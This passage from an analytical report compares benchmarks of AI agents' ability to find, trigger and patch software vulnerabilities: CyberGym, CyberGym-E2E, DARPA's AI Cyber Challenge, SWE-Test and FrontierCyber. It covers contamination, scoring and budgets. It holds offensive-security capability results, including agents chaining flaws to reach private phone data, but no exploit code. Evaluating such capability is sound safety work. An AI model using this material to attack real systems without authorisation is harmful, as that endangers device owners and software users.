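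CyberGym's levels give an idea of how much memory could help. GPT-4.1 scored 7.7 points higher when it had the patch and a stack trace as well as the description. If remembering a patch helped as much as being given this material, a model that remembered half the patches would gain about four points, close to the difference Wang and colleagues measured. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 remembered any patches, since chance could easily explain the difference. But contamination can matter even if a model hasn't memorised a working input.

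The newer flaws could also have been harder for some other reason, but Wang and colleagues found that the saved inputs had similar lengths in both groups, which suggests similar difficulty. The dates also can't rule out that a model had seen the fix for a flaw that the test counts as new, because a patch can become public before the flaw's official disclosure.

This method stops working as models get newer. GPT-4.1's training data ended on 1 June 2024, which left 142 newer flaws in CyberGym. GPT-5's cutoff, on 30 September, left 113, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a month later, left 88. The most recent flaw in CyberGym became public on 21 April 2025, so the test can't be run on the original benchmark for a model with training data that extends past that date.

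Tests on later patches give some indirect evidence about models from 2026. In Anthropic's Windows study, where the models could not have memorised the patches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had success rates within about three points of their CyberGym scores. These models don't need to have seen a flaw in training to reproduce it. But the Windows agents had both the unpatched and patched versions of the program, and the study covered only 21 flaws, so Sonnet 4.6's true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. The close match therefore doesn't rule out some contamination in the CyberGym scores.

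Contamination could also make progress look faster than it is. A newer model has usually had more chance to see the vulnerabilities in the benchmark during training, so its score could rise even if it were no better at understanding unfamiliar code. OpenAI added newer tests for GPT-6 Astra because of concerns like this, and some benchmark developers avoid published bugs altogether.

Replacing old tasks with new ones makes it harder to compare models over time. If last year's model scored 80% on the old tasks and this year's scores 75% on the new ones, the newer model may be worse or the new tasks may be harder. Testers can find out by running last year's model on the new tasks, as long as its developer still offers that model and its training data ended before the flaws in those tasks became public.

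## Test designs between reproduction and open-ended hunting

Testers can leave more of the search to the agent while keeping a fixed test. They can hide the description of a known flaw, write new flaws into real software, ask for something easier to check than a flaw, or set a fixed goal on a real system. Each design gives up some realism or some control.

### Finding, triggering and fixing the same bugs

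*CyberGym-E2E* tests whether agents can take a vulnerability from discovery to repair. It uses 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 OSS-Fuzz projects, and some of the data come from CyberGym. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the vulnerable code and an environment where it can build and run the program. It has to find a flaw, write a PoC and patch the code. In the easier patch-only setting, it gets a working PoC and the crash report and only has to write the patch.

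The testers check end-to-end results in four stages. The agent's PoC must crash the vulnerable program, its patch must stop that crash, and the patched program must still pass the project's own tests. An agent that passes these first three stages has succeeded, whichever flaw it found. The fourth stage checks whether the patch also stops the crash from the known PoC, which indicates whether the agent found the flaw on the testers' list. Unlike CyberGym's Level 0, this scoring credits other flaws and still records rediscovery.

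| Model | Patch-only success | PoC crashes the program | Patch passes the tests | Patch also fixes the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
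| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The first three models attempted an initial set of 615 tasks, and the others attempted all 920. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row.

Most failures came before the first crash. Once GPT-5.4 crashed a program, it wrote an acceptable patch 97% of the time. *CyberGym-E2E* concludes from the gap between the two settings that discovery is the main bottleneck. But the patch-only setting supplies a working PoC, so the gap measures the combined difficulty of finding a flaw and triggering it. To separate them, the testers would need a third setting that gave the agent a description of the flaw but no PoC.

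CyberGym's main task can serve as a rough substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 66.6% of CyberGym's flaws from descriptions. With no spending limit, it found, triggered and fixed the listed flaw in 26.2% of the end-to-end tasks, so its told-to-untold ratio is 2.5, close to GPT-4.1's 2.7 on CyberGym. With the $10 limit, the ratio is 4.2.

These ratios probably overstate how much a description helps, because an end-to-end agent could succeed with any flaw and had no reason to keep looking for the listed one. The agent also had to write a patch, but that made little difference. If Opus 4.6 patched listed flaws as reliably as others, it triggered about 28% of them, and the ratio would be 2.4. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, and the agent software may have differed. Even so, this is the closest thing to a Level 0 result for a 2026 model, and it suggests that a description was still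 valuable.

More than half of each model's acceptable patches, and about two thirds of GPT-5.4's, failed to fix the listed flaw. Many of these patches fixed a different flaw, which could have been a zero-day when the code was new but may since have become public. Others may have involved the listed flaw without fixing it, because some agents only added a check where the program crashed. A different input could still trigger the underlying mistake.

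Counting any flaw can lead to different conclusions about the models than counting only the listed one. GPT-5.4 crashed programs on 20 percentage points more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its lead in fixing the listed flaw was only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Counting any flaw is closer to hunting, where any new flaw is useful. It may also favour models that are good at finding shallow flaws.

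Budgets changed the results almost as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of tasks with $1 to spend, 11.0% with $5, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no spending limit. At $10 it trailed GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, partly because the limit cut off more than half of its runs. A second attempt at the failed tasks, with feedback on what had gone wrong, raised its success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. Someone hunting for undiscovered flaws would get no such feedback, because nobody knows where those flaws are.

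The agents also had an advantage over a real hunter because every program contained at least one memory error that some input could trigger. Some end-to-end agents may have received a description of the flaw as well. *CyberGym-E2E* states that the end-to-end setting withholds all information about the flaw, but its account of successful runs begins with agents picking out function names from a vulnerability description. If they did receive descriptions, the scores overstate how well agents can find flaws unaided.

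Testing on published flaws also risks contamination. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the tasks whose flaws became public before its training cutoff and 13.0% of those whose flaws became public later. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.19) or to a substantial benefit from memory.

### Flaws planted in real software

Testers can avoid using published flaws by writing new ones and planting them in real programs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. DARPA said the final contained 70 planted flaws across 54 million lines of code.

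Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for around 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) analyses the results. All seven systems combined language models with ordinary fuzzers, so we can't credit their success to the models alone.

The 48 scored challenges all came with fuzzing harnesses. In 16, the systems had to search an entire project. In the other 32, they received a recent code change and looked for flaws it had introduced. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so they revealed much of the flaw's location, as a CyberGym description does. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, and the organisers included them only to see whether the systems would find real flaws.

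A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, with fewer points for later submissions. Wrong submissions also lowered its score. If a share *a* of a system's submissions in a challenge was accurate, the organisers multiplied its points by

1 − (1 − *a*)⁴.

A system that was right half the time lost about 6% of its points, and one that was right a fifth of the time lost about 41%. The penalty is mild until most submissions are wrong, but CyberGym does not penalize false alarms at all.

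The teams found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, according to DARPA. The later *SoK* analysis counts 25 real flaws in ten projects. It also puts the total number of planted flaws at 63 instead of 70, perhaps because it leaves out five challenges that had no harness. The teams therefore found 77% of the planted flaws if the total is 70, or 86% if it is 63.

They had done much worse in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in SQLite, according to DARPA (2024). The AIxCC results presentation gives the success rate on planted flaws as 37%, or 22 of 59. Both kinds of discovery therefore increased between the rounds. The final covered 28 software projects and the semifinal five, which explains part of the rise in real finds. But real finds per project also rose, from 0.2 to about 0.64. Larger budgets or buggier projects could explain some of that increase.

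Comparing teams within the final avoids these differences between rounds. Team Atlanta earned the most points for triggering planted flaws, 79.6, and Lacrosse earned the fewest, 1.5. All seven teams found at least one real flaw. Since there were only 25 real flaws, Team Atlanta can have found at most 25 times as many as Lacrosse, although it earned 53 times as many points for planted ones. A very low score on planted flaws was therefore a poor sign of what a system could find in real code. This comparison doesn't show whether the teams in between ranked in the same order on both measures.

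There is reason to doubt that they would, because success on one group of planted flaws did not predict success on another. The challenges used software written in C and in Java. Across the seven teams, the rank correlation between points for triggering C flaws and those for Java flaws was only about 0.04. Theori came first on Java and fifth on C, while 42-b3yond-6ug came second on C and fifth on Java.

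Breakdowns contributed to this. The systems built by Theori and Trail of Bits stopped working partway through the final, after the organisers had released nearly all the Java flaws but not all the C flaws. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 working inputs for a single planted flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. According to *SoK*, a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The scores therefore measure engineering as well as skill at finding flaws. This makes the contest a poor test of the underlying models, though it may be realistic for a company that wants an automated scanner.

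Many of the planted flaws were also easy to find. *SoK* reports that an ordinary parallel fuzzer, run on the harnesses that could reach them, found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or pass through several transformations. But 15 of these 22 were in the challenges that told the systems which lines had changed. The contest is strong evidence that the systems could examine a suspicious change, but weaker evidence that they could choose where to look in a whole project.

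Many of the planted flaws were of different types from the real ones. The organisers had planted memory errors and flaws that let an attacker run commands or read files outside a permitted folder. Of the ten real C flaws, four were signed integer overflows, where a calculation produces a number too large to store, and only two were buffer overflows. Most of the 15 real Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space. Success on planted flaws is useful for judging danger only if it predicts serious discoveries, and the final produced few serious discoveries against which to check this.

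Planting flaws also makes a test less realistic, because the testers decide what a flaw looks like. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag". *ZeroDayBench* (2026) instead moves real flaws into different programs. Each flaw is then a mistake that a programmer really made, and the published patch no longer matches the code exactly. A model that remembers the original flaw may still recognise it.

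### Reaching code instead of finding bugs

A test can also score a step towards triggering a flaw instead of the flaw itself. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find an input that makes a program take a particular branch in its code. Agents have to do this to reach the faulty lines when they trigger a flaw. Scoring only requires checking whether the program took the branch, so nobody has to judge whether a crash is new or serious.

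To make the tasks, the researchers ran a fuzzer on real programs and waited for it to reach a branch it had not reached before. They recorded the branch and kept the successful input secret. The agent gets the source code and the location of the branch. In one version of the test it cannot check its work, while in the other it can submit an input and learn how close it came. The test has 60 tasks from 16 programs, and each run can last up to 24 hours.

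Seven models attempted all the tasks in both versions using Anthropic's Claude Code as their agent software. On average they passed 19.3% without feedback and 36.4% with it. The pass rate is the product of two shares:

pass rate = share of runs that reach the right function × share of those that take the branch.

Without feedback, agents reached the function 62.6% of the time and, once there, met the final condition 30.8% of the time, for a pass rate of about 19%. With feedback, those rates rose to 75.2% and 48.4%, for a pass rate of about 36%. Meeting the final condition was the larger obstacle, and feedback helped more with that than with reaching the function. If feedback had improved only the final step, the pass rate would have risen to about 30%, compared with about 23% if it had improved only the first. Pu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Linux kernel, where agents usually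 reached the relevant code but often failed to trigger the flaw.

Shi and colleagues also ran five of the models in an open contest with no chosen branch. Each model spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting from the inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, by which time it had usually covered the easy code. The score for each measure of coverage was

(final coverage − starting coverage) ÷ (100 − starting coverage),

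so an agent that raised coverage from 60% to 68% would score 0.2. The researchers averaged this over four measures. The agents were also told to look for bugs, and the researchers confirmed these by hand.

| Model | Branches reached with feedback | Branches reached without feedback | Coverage score | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | 50.0% | 0.31 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% | 0.29 | 5 |
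| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.30 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% | 0.28 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.25 | 0 |

In the 12-hour contest, the first model was a preview version of Qwen3.8-Max. The bug counts add up to 18 but include only 13 distinct bugs, because models sometimes found the same one.

The models rank in the same order on the branch tasks with feedback as they do by bugs found, apart from a tie between Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of an agreement this close would be 2 in 120. The coverage scores give nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The match is worse without feedback because Qwen3.7-Max came third on the branch tasks but found no bugs.

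This is better evidence than CyberGym's comparison of two models, because it covers five models and the same researchers counted the bugs for all of them. But with only 60 tasks, a score of 55% has a margin of error of almost 13 points, and GLM-5.2 is just four tasks ahead of the next two models. Half of the 18 finds were in one program, the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The researchers also counted hangs and incorrect behaviour as bugs, so some of the 13 may not matter for security. General ability could again explain why the same models did well at everything.

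Within single programs, coverage was a poorer guide to how many bugs a model found. On CPython, the standard implementation of Python, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest coverage score, 0.33, but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.22 and found two. To find a bug in newly reached code, an agent still has to notice that something is wrong or choose values that make the code fail.

Agent software made an even larger difference here than on CyberGym. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of the tasks with feedback in Claude Code, 13.3% in its developer's own software and none in Terminus 2, a general-purpose program. All seven models came from Chinese developers, so the results don't show how branch scores relate to discovery for the Claude and GPT models that account for most published reproduction scores.

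The branch tasks don't test whether an agent can decide that code is faulty, which is part of hunting. They also cover only branches that a fuzzer has reached, while many remaining zero-days are probably in code that fuzzers either can't reach or run without detecting a fault. But the tasks have no published patch or vulnerability report for an agent to remember, and testers can produce more tasks by running a fuzzer on a newer version of the code.

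### Fixed goals on real systems

*FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gives testers less control than the other designs. Agents attack phones, routers, databases and other real systems with their usual defences switched on. The testers plant no flaws and give no hints, but they set the goal, such as reading a file on a phone, and the agent's starting position, tools and budget. In one challenge, the agent has to write a spreadsheet file that makes a program read memory it should not. In another, its only way into a phone is a text message.

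Testers can easily verify a pass because they hide a secret value that the agent can obtain only by reaching the goal. Obtaining the value also shows that an attacker can use the flaw against the finished product, which a crash in a fuzzing harness does not show.

A failure is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether any route to the goal exists. If a model reaches three goals out of ten, it may have reached every possible goal, or it may have missed up to seven others that were possible. The testers can still say that it did better than a model that reached one goal, but they can't tell how close 30% is to the best possible score.

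Irregular tries to make up for the missing answer key by estimating each challenge's difficulty before any model runs. The estimate depends on such things as how complex the system is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine, and how strong the defences are. Irregular then sorts the challenges into four groups, from Easy to Elite. After the runs, the testers compare the estimates with what the models achieved.

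This comparison can expose bad estimates, for example if models solve more of the Hard challenges than the Easy ones. It reveals little about challenges that every model fails, which may be very hard or impossible. It is also somewhat circular to use models' results to correct a scale that is then used to judge models. Irregular responds by looking at results across a large set of challenges, where errors in single estimates matter less. That works if the errors are mostly random, but if the testers consistently misjudge how hard phone challenges are, for instance, adding more of them will not help.

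Partial credit gives the testers more information about failed attempts. To award it, they place markers in the system that an agent should not be able to see from its starting position. For example, a web page open in a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone. The testers install an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal. When the markers are inconclusive, human experts review the attempt with help from an AI system checked against expert grades, so some of the scoring depends on judgement.

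Real systems also change. Once a vendor fixes or publishes a flaw, the same challenge tests n-day work instead of discovery. Irregular therefore records the challenges, software versions, rules and date of each evaluation as a snapshot, and compares models only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time. A test of one model in June can't be compared with a test of another in September, even on identical software, because information published in between could have helped the second model. A developer who wants to compare a new model with its predecessor has to run both again.

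The early results are encouraging but don't include success rates. Irregular reports that models fully achieved some goals, that successive generations improved measurably, and that the runs exposed previously unknown flaws in several products, which it was reporting to the vendors. In one phone challenge, a model combined several flaws to reach private information. These results show that agents can discover vulnerabilities under the test's conditions. Without scores for named models, they can't show whether the models that do best on reproduction also do best on this test.

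### The designs side by side

The table places these designs between CyberGym's main task and an ordinary hunt for zero-days. "Known total" means the testers know how many successes are possible.

| Design | Description given | Harness given | Known total | Repeatability | Exposure to contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym Level 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | High, because the flaws and patches are public |
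| *CyberGym-E2E*, end-to-end | Withheld, though the paper is inconsistent | Yes, with the build environment | For listed flaws only | High | High, for the same reason |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | No, but most challenges showed the changed code | Yes, in scored challenges | For planted flaws only | Moderate, because the full systems are costly to rerun | Low during the contest, higher once the challenges are public |
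| *SWE-Test*, chosen branches | The location of a branch, but no flaw | Yes | Yes | High | Low, because the winning inputs are secret |
| *SWE-Test*, 12-hour contest | No | Yes, with a fuzzer's saved inputs | For coverage, but not for bugs | High for coverage, low for new bugs | Low until the bugs become public |
| *FrontierCyber*, current systems | No, only a goal | No, the agent faces the real system | No | Only within one snapshot and at one time | Low until the flaws become public |
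| Open-ended hunting | No | Sometimes | No | Low | Low for flaws that are still unknown |
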